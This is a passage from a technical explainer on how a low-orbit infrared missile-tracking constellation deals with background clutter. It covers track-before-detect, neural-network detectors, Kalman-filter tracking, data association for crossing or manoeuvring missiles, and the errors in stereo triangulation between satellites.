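The Gaussian figures stop being useful once even a few pixels vary much more than the rest. Suppose that one pixel in 10,000 lies on a cloud edge or in glint, and that after background subtraction these pixels vary five times as much as ordinary ones. With a single threshold for the whole image, set at 4.75 ordinary standard deviations, the satellite gets about 3,000 false detections a second instead of 168. Raising the threshold to 6 standard deviations reduces this only to about 1,900, whereas with purely Gaussian noise it would cut false detections by a factor of a thousand. Limiting them to one per billion pixel readings would take a threshold of about 21 standard deviations instead of 6, so a target would have to be about three and a half times as bright to be detected.

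Noisy pixels have a similar effect. A pixel with twice the average noise exceeds a threshold of 4.75 in almost 1 per cent of images. The 16,800 noisy pixels estimated above would therefore add nearly 1,500 false detections a second unless the processor ignored them.

**Pointing jitter** can create false signal. If the satellite shakes between two images and the software doesn't fully correct for it, subtracting one image from the other leaves a residue wherever the brightness changes steeply. In *Jitter-Caused Clutter and Drift-Caused Clutter of Staring Infrared Sensor in Geostationary Orbit*, Bian, Zhou and Li (2023) model this clutter as the steepness of the change in background brightness multiplied by an angle that represents the effect of the jitter. They trace the shaking to the cooler that keeps the detector cold and the spinning wheels that steer the satellite. Their model is for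 a geosynchronous satellite, where the scene hardly moves, but the same multiplication applies in low orbit.

In an assumed example, neighbouring pixels at a cloud edge differ by 1,000 of the sensor's 16,384 brightness levels, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 levels. Even a misalignment of one twentieth of a pixel would leave a residue of 50 levels, or five standard deviations, which is above the 4.75 threshold. A misalignment of half a pixel, the accuracy achieved against a dark sky, would leave 500 levels.

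**Parallax** limits what better alignment can achieve. Clouds are closer to the satellite than the ground is, so they move across the image slightly faster, and no single shift lines up both. For the notional sensor, a cloud top 10 km high directly below the satellite drifts against the ground by about 0.15 pixels a second. This hardly matters between consecutive images, but comparing the cloud edge described above with an image from one second earlier leaves a residue of 150 levels. Averaging over a longer period would reduce random noise but give clouds more time to drift.

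**Sun glint** is harder to predict because it depends on small features of the landscape. *A Contextual Fire Detection Algorithm for Simulated HJ-1B Imagery* says that small bodies of water, wet soil and thin, high cirrus clouds can reflect sunlight like a mirror and cause false alarms. One remedy it describes is to reject pixels where a mirror would reflect sunlight close to the direction of the satellite. This takes little computation because the positions of the Sun and the satellite are known, but a missile that passes over a rejected area goes undetected.

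*Small Infrared Target Detection by Region-Adaptive Clutter Rejection*, which deals with sensors at sea, treats clouds and glint as separate problems. Software can reject clouds by the shape of the background, and glint by its motion or by how it changes over time. Motion is a less reliable clue from orbit, because the point where sunlight reflects towards a satellite moves across the ground with the satellite. A string of small lakes can therefore flash one after another and look rather like a moving source.

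The constant-false-alarm-rate rule deals with part of this, because the measured σ_b rises near a cloud edge and the threshold rises with it. The processor then reports fewer false detections there but misses more real targets. If the local variation is five times as large, a target has to be five times as bright to stand out equally well.

The rule also needs enough pixels to measure the variation. The methods that Bouwmans and colleagues review typically use neighbourhoods of 3 × 3 to 15 × 15 pixels. With about 200 surrounding pixels, the estimate of σ_b is usually off by about 5 per cent, even in pure Gaussian noise. If the threshold is set for a false-alarm rate of one in a million, an estimate that is 5 per cent too low triples that rate. A larger neighbourhood would give a steadier estimate, but it would more often include both cloud and sea, and the estimate would then fit neither.

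### Adding up the signal before deciding

Applying a brightness threshold to each image separately discards any target that is slightly too dim, even if it appears just below the threshold in every image. *Track-before-detect* instead adds up the brightness along each path a target could have taken through a series of images, then applies a threshold to the total.

Adding n images along the correct path multiplies the signal by n, but it multiplies random noise only by the square root of n. The ratio therefore improves as

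SCRₙ = √n × SCR₁

where SCR₁ is the ratio in one image and SCRₙ the ratio in the sum. *Technical Note* uses a version of this called synthetic tracking. In its images, a faint star gave about 8 detected photons in a fiftieth of a second, against electronic noise of 5 electrons. Including the randomness of the photons themselves, that is a ratio of about 1.4, too low for any practical threshold. Adding 25 images, or half a second of data, would raise it to about 7.

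Nobody knows the correct path in advance, so the processor has to search many. Suppose the notional satellite adds up ten images and tries about 100 combinations of speed and direction from every pixel, assuming straight paths, for a total of 1.7 billion paths. Repeating the search with each new image takes about 170 billion additions a second, a thousand times as many operations as comparing each pixel once with a threshold.

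Testing more paths also creates more chances for noise to add up to something that looks like a target. Keeping the false-alarm rate at one in a million per pixel limits each path to a false-alarm probability of one in 100 million, which requires a threshold of 5.61. A target would then have an even chance of detection at an SCR of 1.8 per image, compared with 4.75 before. The method would find targets 2.7 times fainter, but it would need a thousand times the computing and add a delay of about a second.

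If a turning missile can stay in its pixel or move to any of the eight neighbours with each new image, it has almost 390 million possible paths from each starting pixel over ten images. Dynamic programming avoids checking them all by keeping, for each pixel, only the highest total brightness of any path that ends there. When a new image arrives, the software compares the totals for the nine possible previous positions, takes the highest and adds the pixel's new brightness. This takes only about 1.5 billion comparisons a second on the notional satellite. Always choosing the highest of nine totals also favours noise that happens to be bright, so the threshold has to rise further.

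The idea is old. Both *A Unified Analysis for Dynamic Programming Track-Before-Detect Algorithms* (2025) and *A Sequential Detection and Tracking of Very Low SNR Objects* (2023) cite Barniv's early paper on dynamic programming for dim moving targets. They also cite work on particle filters, which follow many random guesses about the target's position and speed instead of checking every pixel.

Track-before-detect works very well against random noise but much less well against clutter. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021), which looks for the faint streaks that satellites leave in telescope images, assumes that earlier processing has removed the clutter and left only Gaussian noise. A cloud edge drifting steadily across the ground leaves a residue in every image, and adding up the images strengthens that residue just as it strengthens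 a missile's signal. The software can ignore very slow paths, since the glider in the earlier example moves through the image about 20 times as fast as a high cloud. But that would also exclude a missile flying almost straight towards the satellite, which barely moves across the image.

### Classical filters and neural networks

The filters described so far follow rules that engineers write by hand, whereas a neural network learns from labelled examples what a target looks like. Most of the research is now on networks. Bouwmans and colleagues cover more than 1,000 papers, 558 of them on deep learning, and attribute at least 70 per cent of publications in the field to laboratories in China. The methods used on the Tracking Layer seem to be unpublished, so this literature shows what published methods can do, but not which methods the US satellites use.

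*FeedbackSTS-Det* (2026) has the closest public comparison to the Tracking Layer's task. It tests old and new methods on IRSatVideo-LEO, a dataset of 91,022 images in 200 sequences, made from real satellite images and simulated satellite motion. The table gives some of the results, and its last column multiplies the false-alarm rate by the notional satellite's 168 million pixels a second.

| Method | Type | Images it uses | Targets detected | False pixels per million | False pixels a second, notional satellite |
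|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopHat | Classical | One | 27.5% | 3.3 | 550 |
| PSTNN | Classical | One | 46.3% | 61.3 | 10,300 |
| 4DISDT | Classical | Several | 78.2% | 1.8 | 300 |
| ACM | Network | One | 72.9% | 7.3 | 1,200 |
| DNA-Net | Network | One | 0.9% | 0.2 | 35 |
| ResUNet_RFR | Network | Several | 90.8% | 6.0 | 1,000 |
| FeedbackSTS-Det-T2 | Network | Several | 95.3% | 0.55 | 90 |

The best network clearly beats the classical filters, but using several images seems to matter about as much as using a network. 4DISDT, a classical method, detects more targets than any of the single-image networks in the comparison, and it raises fewer false alarms than ACM, the best of those networks. *You Only Look Omni Gradient Backpropagation for Moving Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) also finds that the advantage of multi-image methods grows as the scenes get harder. In its results, a single-image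 filter from 1999 finds 54 per cent of the targets in an easy dataset, 9 per cent in a medium one and 1.5 per cent in a hard one. The easy scenes hardly move, so subtracting one image from the next is often enough to find the target.

The first comparison calls for some caution because it comes from the FeedbackSTS-Det paper itself, which retrained the competing networks with the same settings. DNA-Net detected 60 per cent of targets in the paper's other dataset and less than 1 per cent in this one, which looks more like a failed training run than the limit of the method.

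Even the best result is modest compared with the threshold table. At 0.55 false pixels per million, 100 satellites would produce about 800 million false pixels a day, although one false object can cover several pixels.

A network can detect targets well against backgrounds like those it was trained on and badly against others. Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection*, trained 14 networks on each of three datasets and tested them on all three. One network, MSHNet, detected 93.3 per cent of targets when trained and tested on the same dataset, IRSTD-1k, with 11.5 false pixels per million. On a different dataset, NUDT, it detected 77.1 per cent, with 65.6 false pixels per million. On the notional satellite, the higher rate would produce about 11,000 false pixels a second.

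Among networks tested on the dataset they were trained on, SCTransNet had the fewest false alarms, but it lost that lead elsewhere. Trained on NUDT, it had 3.9 false pixels per million there and 89.5 on IRSTD-1k. Networks trained on IRSTD-1k, however, often did better on a third dataset, SIRST, than on their own. Pang and colleagues suggest that IRSTD-1k adds difficult ground scenes, such as woods and buildings, to the sky scenes typical of SIRST. Training on harder backgrounds therefore seems to help, but only if developers know which backgrounds to include.

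Classical filters need no training data, but their performance can still vary widely between datasets. *FeedbackSTS-Det* reports that 4DISDT fell from 78 per cent on the simulated satellite sequences to 16 per cent on the other dataset, where it produced 58 times as many false pixels. A classical filter's failures are easier to explain, because its assumptions about the background are explicit.

**Small test sets.** *LCMamNet* (2026) lists three widely used datasets of 1,001, 427 and 1,327 images. The test portion of IRSTD-1k has 201 images, which researchers reduce to 256 × 256 pixels, giving 13 million pixels in total. A single image from the notional sensor has more. A method with a false-alarm rate of one per billion pixels would average one false pixel in 76 such tests, so these datasets cannot show whether any method reaches that rate.

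With about six billion pixels at the same size, IRSatVideo-LEO is large enough in principle, but only for the backgrounds it contains. *Beyond Motion Cues and Structural Sparsity* (2025) uses images from a real sensor in low orbit, but they show space debris, not missiles above the Earth. Bouwmans and colleagues conclude that the field still lacks a single large, realistic dataset that covers the range of real conditions.

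The FeedbackSTS-Det-T2 network needs about 79 billion operations to process 11 images of 256 × 256 pixels. One notional image contains 256 squares of that size, so running the network on all of them would take about 18 trillion operations a second, roughly a hundred times as many as the straight-path search above. The developers trained the network on six high-end graphics cards, which no small satellite could power.

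It would take less computation to have a classical filter pick out candidates and run the network only on small patches around them. At one false detection per million pixels, the network would check 168 patches a second instead of 2,560 squares. It could remove the filter's false alarms, but it could not recover a target the filter had missed.

### What the demonstrators showed

Most of this remains untested on the kind of satellite the Space Development Agency is buying. Defence officials told GAO that detecting targets in heavy clutter is the most uncertain aspect of the Tracking Layer. Each contractor has to demonstrate its sensor and clutter-suppression software together in orbit. The Pentagon's test organisations also had doubts about following dim objects from low orbit, because earlier infrared satellites mostly looked for brighter ones.

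The agency at least partly disagrees. It told GAO that its Tranche 0 contractors had shown several times that their algorithms could suppress background clutter for a range of target types seen from low orbit. It expects the lessons to apply to the next two tranches, since several contractors in those tranches use the same supplier for their sensors and algorithms.

Both accounts may be right, because suppressing clutter in recorded images is easier than doing so on board and in time. One contractor's satellites flew without the on-board software until the first upload in March 2025, so any earlier demonstration with their data must have been on the ground, where engineers can adjust a filter and rerun it on the same recording until it works. The contractor also told GAO that limited opportunities to send data down and problems with other parts of the satellites had restricted what it could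 learn about the sensor's performance.

The demonstrations also relied on an operator's cue. In a cued ten-minute recording, the notional sensor would produce about 100,000 false detections at a rate of one in a million. Engineers who know when and where a missile flew can ignore nearly all of them and check whether the software found the missile. This test is a good measure of the chance of detecting a target, but it gives very little evidence of how often the software would raise a false alarm while watching the whole Earth for months. The agency will try to detect launches without a cue for the first time in Tranche 1.

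## Joining detections into tracks

Without a cue, software on the satellite has to find the missile among all the other detections. It looks for detections in successive images that lie along a plausible path. *Autonomous Angles-Only Multitarget Tracking for Spacecraft Swarms* (Kruger and D'Amico, 2021) divides this work into five steps, which a tracker repeats with every image. The tracker collects the new detections, predicts where each existing track should appear, draws a region called a *gate* around each prediction, decides which detection in the gate belongs to the track, and then starts, confirms or deletes tracks. Random noise hardly ever produces a confirmed track, but persistent clutter often does. Missiles that fly close together or turn sharply can also cause tracking errors.

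### Prediction, correction and the gate

Most trackers predict and correct with some form of Kalman filter. For each track, the filter stores an estimate x̂ of the object's state, here its position in the image and its speed across it, and a covariance matrix P, which describes how uncertain the estimate is. It predicts the next state as follows:

x̂⁻ = F x̂

P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q

The minus sign marks a predicted value. F moves the object forward by one image, in the simplest case by adding its speed to its position. Q adds uncertainty for any motion that F leaves out, such as a turn. When a detection arrives at position z, the filter corrects the prediction:

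S = H P⁻ Hᵀ + R

K = P⁻ Hᵀ S⁻¹

x̂ = x̂⁻ + K(z − H x̂⁻)

P = P⁻ − K H P⁻

H selects the position, which is the part of the state that the sensor measures, and R describes the measurement error. S is the expected scatter between prediction and detection, and the gain K determines how far the estimate moves towards the detection. Suppose that along one axis the prediction has a standard deviation of 1 pixel and the detection has a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels. The gain is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.8. A detection one pixel to the right of the prediction therefore moves the estimate 0.8 pixels to the right, and the estimate's standard deviation falls to 0.45 pixels.

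For a coasting ballistic missile, gravity gives a much better prediction than a straight line. Serakos (2014), in *On BMD Target Tracking*, a US Navy paper on ballistic missile defence, uses

dv/dt = −μp / |p|³

where p is the missile's position measured from the Earth's centre, v its velocity and μ a constant for the strength of the Earth's gravity. The extended Kalman filter in the paper approximates this curved motion by a straight line over each short time step. It needs a position in three dimensions, however, and a single satellite does not measure distance, so the example here stays within the image.

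The gate uses the same scatter S. The software computes the squared distance between a detection and the prediction, in units of that scatter:

d² = (z − H x̂⁻)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − H x̂⁻)

The algorithm ignores the detection for this track if d² exceeds a limit. For a position in two dimensions, a limit of 9.21 keeps 99 per cent of the object's own detections and a limit of 13.82 keeps 99.9 per cent. Kropfreiter, Meyer and colleagues tried both limits in *Track Coalescence and Repulsion in Multitarget Tracking* (2023) and got similar results. With a scatter of about 0.93 pixels in each direction, the 99 per cent limit accepts detections within an area of 25 pixels.

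### Confirming a track

A single detection proves very little, so the software starts a tentative track and waits for more. Suppose it confirms the track if a detection appears in the gate in each of the next three images. At a false-alarm probability of one in a million, the notional constellation of 100 satellites produces about 16,800 false detections a second. The chance that noise puts another one in a 25-pixel gate is 25 in a million per image. Noise alone would therefore produce false tracks, meaning tracks without a missile behind them, at a rate of

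16,800 × (25 × 10⁻⁶)³ ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per second

or about one in 120 years. The gate is also large enough for the first step, when the software does not yet know the object's speed. Directly below the satellite, an object would have to fly at about 10 km per second to leave a square of 5 × 5 pixels within a tenth of a second.

The next table shows how often noise would pass shorter tests and lower thresholds anywhere in the constellation.

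| False-alarm probability per pixel | Two detections in a row | Three in a row | Four in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | Every 2.4 seconds | About once a day | Once in 120 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 42 a second | Every 95 seconds | Every 4.4 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,200 a second | 10 a second | Every 38 seconds |

Engineers can use this margin to lower the detection threshold. If they accept one false track from noise every four days, the satellite's chance of detecting a target with a signal-to-clutter ratio of 5 rises from 60 to 77 per cent per image.

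The test also rejects real missiles. At a 60 per cent chance of detection, only 22 per cent of first detections would be followed by three more in a row. A target with a ratio of 3, which the satellite detects in only 4 per cent of images, would take about 11 hours on average to produce four detections in a row. Trackers therefore usually allow gaps. If the software requires three more detections anywhere in the next seven images, it confirms 90 per cent of real tracks at the same 60 per cent chance. There are 35 ways to place three detections in seven images, so noise would produce a false track about every three and a half years if the gate stayed the same size. Kropfreiter and colleagues, whose simulated sensor detects each target only half the time, require 8 detections in 16 images for one method and 12 in 24 for others.

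Another approach gives every track a running score. In Serakos, the score rises when the software assigns a detection to the track and falls when it finds none. The software confirms the track if the score rises above an upper limit and deletes it if the score falls below a lower one. Kruger and D'Amico explain the usual score L as the logarithm of the odds that the track is real, which makes its probability eᴸ / (1 + eᴸ). A score of 0 therefore means a probability of 50 per cent, and a score of 3 means about 95 per cent.

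All these noise figures assume that successive images are independent, which isn't true of clutter or even of noisy pixels. About every ten seconds, some pixel in the constellation with twice the average noise would exceed the threshold four times in a row and, like a hot pixel, look like a fast-moving object. Engineers can prevent this by having the software ignore those pixels, but this doesn't work for clouds and glint, which don't stay in known places on the detector.

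In the earlier example of cloud edges and glint, an affected pixel exceeds the threshold 17 per cent of the time. Even if the brightness of these pixels varied independently from image to image, each satellite would get about 14 runs of four consecutive detections every second. Real cloud edges would produce more of these runs because they can leave a residue in every image.

Rules about motion remove some of these tracks. Kruger and D'Amico require an object to stay below a maximum speed, keep a fairly steady speed, avoid sharp corners, turn in a consistent direction and appear near its predicted position. A minimum speed would remove most cloud edges, but not glint that moves over the ground with the satellite. A missile tracker could not adopt all five rules unchanged, because they suit the regular orbits of spacecraft, and a weaving glider would not turn in a consistent direction.

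### Choosing between pairings

When several detections fall in several gates, the software has to decide which detection belongs to which track. It fills a table with a score for every pair, then looks for the set of pairs with the best total score. In Serakos, each detection can also start a new track, so m detections and n tracks make a table of m rows and m + n columns.

With 20 detections and 20 tracks, there are 20!, or 2.4 × 10¹⁸, ways to give every track its own detection. A computer checking a billion a second would need 77 years to try them all. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all, in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the number of tracks, or about 8,000 steps for 20 tracks. Serakos suggests an auction algorithm, which gives each track a price and raises that price while more than one detection fits the track best, until every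 detection has a different track.

The problem becomes much harder with three or more images or sensors. Three positions, unlike two, show whether an object keeps a steady speed, so it is useful to score each triple of detections as a whole. With 20 detections in each of three images, there are 5.9 × 10³⁶ ways to form 20 separate triples. Finding the best set is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the number of detections, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. If a triple's score is just the sum of the scores of its successive pairs, the problem becomes easy again, but then the software cannot compare the object's speed between one pair and the next.

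NP-hardness describes the worst cases. If 20 tracks fall into ten pairs and no pair's gates overlap another's, the software can treat each pair separately, with only two ways to match detections to tracks in each. A large salvo is harder because many gates may overlap at once.

### When two missiles cross

A small example shows how the four main families of association methods differ. Two missiles, A and B, are crossing in the image. Along one line, the filter predicts A at 0 pixels and B at 1 pixel, with an expected scatter of one pixel. Detections arrive at 0.8 and 2.0 pixels, and for simplicity each missile has produced exactly one of them.

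Suppose tracks A and B have predicted positions of 0 and 1 pixels, and detections appear at 0.8 and 2.0. The crudest form of nearest-neighbour assignment matches the closest pair first, so B gets the detection at 0.8 and A gets the one at 2.0, two pixels from its prediction. Global nearest neighbour instead chooses the pairing with the smallest total squared distance. Assigning 0.8 to A and 2.0 to B gives a total of 1.64, while the reverse gives 4.04, so it keeps the first pairing and discards the second. However, in Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one pixel, the first pairing is only 77 per cent likely to be correct.

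Joint probabilistic data association (JPDA) uses both pairings, weighted by their probabilities. It updates A as though its detection were at 1.08 and B as though its detection were at 1.72. These positions are 0.64 pixels apart, while the actual detections are 1.2 pixels apart. JPDA avoids committing to a wrong pairing, but it causes the tracks to drift together.

Multiple-hypothesis tracking (MHT) keeps both pairings as separate hypotheses and uses later images to choose between them. If the next few images are 20 times more likely under the second pairing than under the first, the second pairing's probability rises from 23 to 86 per cent, and the software can switch to it.

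Random-finite-set filters treat all the objects as one set and estimate how many there are as well as where they are. The simplest is the probability hypothesis density (PHD) filter, which keeps a map of how many objects to expect in each area. Near the crossing, the map would ideally add up to two missiles, but it would not record which was A. Labelled versions keep the identities. Cai, Xue and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robust Multi-Sensor Multi-Target Tracking Using Possibility Labeled Multi-Bernoulli Filter* that the full labelled version carries many hypotheses, and that a simpler one needs less computation because it reduces them to one. Their version accepts a range for the chance of detecting a target instead of one exact value. This would be useful for missile warning, because nobody knows in advance how bright a new missile will be.

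Kruger and D'Amico compared all four families in 900 simulations of one spacecraft following three others for two orbits. The simulated camera took an image every two minutes, and each image contained three to ten stray points. Precision is the share of assignments that are correct, and recall is the share of a target's detections that the software assigns to that target.

| Method | What it keeps | What it discards | Precision | Recall | Time per image |
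|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global nearest neighbour | The best pairing | Every other pairing, at once | 80.7% | 87.8% | 30 ms |
| JPDA | A weighted average for each track | Which detection was whose | 78.8% | 71.1% | 90 ms |
| MHT | Several pairings over several images | Unlikely and old alternatives | 82.2% | 77.2% | 163 ms |
| PHD filter | Expected number of objects in each area | Identities, in its simplest form | 90.0% | 55.3% | 50 ms |

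MHT takes more than five times as long as global nearest neighbour here and is hardly more precise. Kruger and D'Amico's method, a form of MHT with the rules about motion described above, reaches 99.7 per cent precision and 95.9 per cent recall in 18 milliseconds. Good knowledge of how the targets move therefore seems to matter more than the choice of family. This conclusion is tentative because the rival methods came from a standard software package, while the new one was built for exactly these targets. Missiles also move less regularly than satellites, although ten images a second should make them easier to follow from one image to the next.

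Kropfreiter and colleagues tested how tracking algorithms handle targets that come close together. They ran each scenario 1,000 times over 300 time steps, with a 50 per cent chance of detection, an average of ten clutter points per step and a position error of 10 metres. In one scenario, two targets cross and stay within 20 metres of each other for about 50 steps. MHT places them too far apart while they are close, and JPDA keeps its tracks too close together after the targets have separated. Under MHT, the tracks also tend to "bounce" off each other rather than cross. In missile warning, a bounce would leave both tracks in roughly the right places but attach each missile's earlier path, and so its launch point, to the other missile.

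The paper also derives how far a definite choice pushes two objects apart. If they are a distance d apart, in units of the measurement error, and the software always assigns the detections in order along the line, the average distance it reports is too large by

2Δ = 2[e^(−d²/4) / √π − d Q(d/√2)]

where Q is the share of a bell curve above the given value, as before. Two objects one unit apart would appear 1.4 units apart on average, but at three units the error is below 0.02. It arises because noise sometimes reverses the order of the detections, and the software then assigns each one to the wrong object.

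For missile warning, miscounting targets would be more serious than swapping their labels. In another scenario, two targets fly side by side for the first 150 steps. JPDA reports only one track until they separate, whereas MHT reports both. JPDA also slows down sharply as more targets come together. Its median time for 300 steps rises from 1.4 seconds with six targets to 84 seconds with nine, and the slowest run takes more than two and a half hours. By comparison, the notional satellite would produce 300 images in 30 seconds. A newer method, belief propagation, approximates the same averages by repeatedly exchanging probabilities between tracks and detections. It takes 31 seconds with nine targets and separates close targets better, but it tends to be overconfident.

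These simulations assume that the sensor always detects two close targets as separate points, but a real sensor may merge them. When Kruger and D'Amico gave their method simulated images instead of ready-made positions, its recall fell from 95.9 to 85.3 per cent, mainly because spots of light overlapped.

Public tests on simulated missile-warning images are small, and the two described here have far fewer targets than a salvo of 200 missiles. *Space-Based Focal Plane Ambiguous Measurement Ballistic Target MeMber Tracking* applies a random-finite-set filter to four missiles in their boost phase, seen from geosynchronous orbit at one image a second. *Robust PMBM Filter with Unknown Detection Probability Based on Feature Estimation* follows nine objects in space through 5,400 infrared images and reports that its filter works.

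### When a glider turns

Besides gravity, a glider's path depends on lift, drag and its bank angle, none of which a tracker can measure directly. Shao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) note in *A Hierarchical Adaptive Moment Matching Multiple Model Tracking Method* that the start, strength and frequency of a glider's manoeuvres are usually unknown too.

At ten images a second, a glider's turn hardly matters from one image to the next. A sideways acceleration of 30 metres per second squared, about three times gravity, moves the glider only 15 centimetres off a straight path in a tenth of a second, while a notional pixel covers half a kilometre. But if cloud or glint hides the glider for ten seconds, it will be 1.5 km, or three pixels, from a straight-line prediction, just outside a fixed 25-pixel gate. Its sideways speed will also have changed by 300 metres per second, which matters a great deal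 for interception.

The simplest remedy is to increase Q, so that the filter gives its prediction less weight and follows new detections more closely. Kropfreiter and colleagues set Q 1,000 times as high for targets that change direction as for targets that drift almost straight. But a larger Q makes the estimate noisier and the gate wider. If the gate doubles in area, noise passes the test of four in a row eight times as often, and more clutter gets in. *Reinforcement Learning for Target Jerk Estimation in Interceptor Homing Phase* (2026) argues that a filter cannot simply treat rapid changes in a target's motion as noise.

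An interacting multiple model (IMM) filter runs several Kalman filters side by side, each with a different assumption about the motion. *Optical Target Tracking by Scheduled Range Measurements* (2017) uses three, for constant velocity, constant acceleration and a steady turn. *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Guidance Law with Target Input Estimation* (2026) describes the four steps of the method. The software first restarts each filter from a mixture of all the estimates, to allow for a change of motion since the last image. It then runs the filters, updates the probability of each model and combines their estimates. The new probability of model j is

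μⱼ = cⱼΛⱼ / Σᵢ cᵢΛᵢ, with cⱼ = Σᵢ πᵢⱼμᵢ(old)

where πᵢⱼ is the assumed chance of a switch from model i to model j, and Λⱼ measures how well model j predicted the detection.

Suppose that a filter has two models, one for straight flight with a probability of 90 per cent and one for a turn with a probability of 10 per cent, and that the missile has a 5 per cent chance of switching between them at each step. If the next detection is ten times as likely under the turn model, the probability of a turn rises to 62 per cent. After a second detection like it, the probability is 94 per cent. The filter therefore responds quickly to a clear turn, and its estimates stay fairly smooth in straight flight.

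The models have to cover how the target moves. The 2026 paper on interceptor homing uses seven filters, one for constant acceleration and six for rapidly changing acceleration, one for each direction along each of three axes. Shao and colleagues model a glider's motion along each axis as random manoeuvres, regular skipping, or nothing beyond small disturbances. This makes 27 combinations, of which they keep 25.

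Running every model all the time would take a lot of computation, and according to Shao and colleagues, too many models compete with each other and reduce accuracy. Their method drops models that have fitted badly for several steps in a row and brings in others. They report better accuracy and faster convergence in simulations, but the simulations use radar, which measures distance. A single infrared satellite gets less information, because a turn directly towards or away from it barely changes the object's position in the image.

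### What pruning removes

Keeping alternatives open quickly becomes impractical. Kruger and D'Amico give an example with two tracks and four detections. Three detections lie in the first track's gate, and two of these also lie in the second's. Each track can also go without a detection, so there are ten consistent explanations. If every image were equally ambiguous, there would be a million explanations after six images, which the notional satellite takes in just over half a second.

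MHT therefore deletes, or *prunes*, most hypotheses. It can drop those with low scores, keep only a fixed number of the best, or make final decisions about images older than a certain age. The MHT software that Kropfreiter and colleagues tested looks back five steps, which would be half a second at ten images a second. Two missiles that cross at a relative speed of 1 km per second stay within a pixel of each other for about a second, so the software would have to decide which is which before they separated.

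In the crossing example, this could mean deleting a pairing that still had a 23 per cent chance of being right, and later images could not restore it. Even with a stricter rule that deletes an alternative only when its probability falls to 5 per cent, the software would delete the correct one about once in 20 such decisions, assuming its probabilities are accurate.

The motion models may not be accurate for an unfamiliar weapon. If a glider turns in a way that none of them covers, its real path gets a low score, and the software may discard it and keep a smoother path through clutter.

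Kruger and D'Amico note that MHT can output only the most likely track for each target. The operator then never sees the discarded hypotheses, and can't distinguish a track that was only slightly more likely than an alternative from one that had no alternative. Tentative tracks that fail the confirmation test are also hidden from the operator. The software can instead output an average over the alternatives, but the average may not match any actual set of detections. In the crossing example, it could place a missile between two detections, where the sensor detected nothing.

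A third option is to pass on a warning that the choice was close. Kruger and D'Amico's method marks an assignment as ambiguous unless the best hypothesis beats the second best by a factor of two and the detection has belonged to the target's best track for at least three images. Their software withholds ambiguous detections from the navigation filter because one wrong detection can spoil the filter's estimate. Missile-warning software could send the track anyway and attach the mark, which would take one extra bit in a 2,000-bit message.

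## Combining the views of several satellites

A two-dimensional track gives no distance, so a second satellite has to view the missile from another direction. The missile should be where the two sight lines meet. Dahlgren treats simultaneous views from two satellites, called stereo coverage, as the minimum for an infrared constellation. The calculation is easy for one missile seen from two well-separated directions at the same moment, but many missiles, small pointing errors and late messages make it much harder.

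### From sight lines to a position

A single satellite can sometimes estimate distance because it moves. In ten seconds, a satellite at 1,000 km travels about 74 km, which changes the direction to an object 2,000 km away by about two degrees. Gravity largely determines a coasting missile's path, so software can work out which distance fits the changing directions. But a glider may turn during those ten seconds, and the turn can look the same as a difference in distance.

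Two sight lines from the same moment give a position without any assumption about the missile's motion. Because of small errors, the lines usually pass close to each other without touching. Loeb, Delacroix and colleagues (2026), in *An Assessment of the Triangulation Capabilities of a Multi-Site All-Sky Infrared Camera*, describe a solution for infrared cameras on the ground that look for unidentified objects in the sky. Their software finds the point p with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to all the sight lines:

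minimise Σ wᵢ |(I − uᵢuᵢᵀ)(p − sᵢ)|²

For satellites, sᵢ is the position of satellite i, uᵢ is a vector of length one along its sight line, and I is the identity matrix. The first bracket removes the part of p − sᵢ that runs along the sight line, which leaves the distance from the line. The solution is

p = [Σ wᵢ(I − uᵢuᵢᵀ)]⁻¹ Σ wᵢ(I − uᵢuᵢᵀ)sᵢ

Loeb and colleagues weight each camera by its pointing error and its distance from the object. A natural choice is wᵢ = 1/(rᵢσᵢ)², where rᵢ is the distance and σᵢ the pointing error, which gives close, accurate sensors more weight. The distances are unknown at first, so the software can start with equal weights and repeat the calculation with the distances it finds. With only one satellite, the matrix in square brackets has no inverse, so the equation has no unique solution. If there are two sight lines and they are nearly parallel, the inverse exists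 but contains very large numbers, which turn small errors in direction into large errors in position.

A pointing error of 100 microradians, about a fifth of a pixel on the notional sensor, moves the sight line sideways by 200 m at a distance of 2,000 km. Timing errors can be just as important. If the software treats two images as simultaneous but they were taken 50 milliseconds apart, a missile flying at 7 km per second has moved 350 m between them. The satellites also move at more than 7 km per second, so a clock that is wrong by 50 milliseconds misplaces the satellite by more than 350 m.

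The angle γ between the sight lines determines how much these errors grow. If each line has an independent sideways error e, the position error along the lines is about

e / (√2 sin(γ/2))

A timing error that shifts only one line sideways by e moves the crossing point by e / sin γ. The table shows the results of both formulas for a missile 2,000 km from each satellite.

| Angle between the sight lines | Position error from 100 microradians of pointing error | Shift from 50 milliseconds of timing error |
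|---|---|---|
| 90° | 200 m | 350 m |
| 60° | 280 m | 400 m |
| 30° | 550 m | 700 m |
| 10° | 1.6 km | 2.0 km |
| 2° | 8.1 km | 10 km |

Sight lines are also nearly parallel when two satellites view a missile from opposite sides. Neighbouring satellites in a Tranche 1 ring of seven are about 6,400 km apart. If a glider is midway between them at an altitude of 50 km, their sight lines meet at 172 degrees, which locates it as poorly as an angle of 8 degrees would. The same pointing error would put the glider's estimated position more than 3 km from its true one. A satellite in another orbital plane could greatly reduce that error.

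Dahlgren simulated how many satellites it would take to provide continuous stereo coverage of the whole Earth. At an altitude of 1,000 km, one design needed 135 satellites with a 120-degree field of view, and another needed 312 with a 110-degree field of view. The designs are illustrative. They allow for glare from the Sun, but they count a place as covered whenever two satellites have a line of sight to it, even if the angle between them is poor. The 190 satellites on order fall between the two figures, so whether they are enough may depend on how well their sensors see near the horizon. The 36 satellites the agency ordered in July 2026 are part of a design for "global stereo coverage", according to *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*.

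### False crossings

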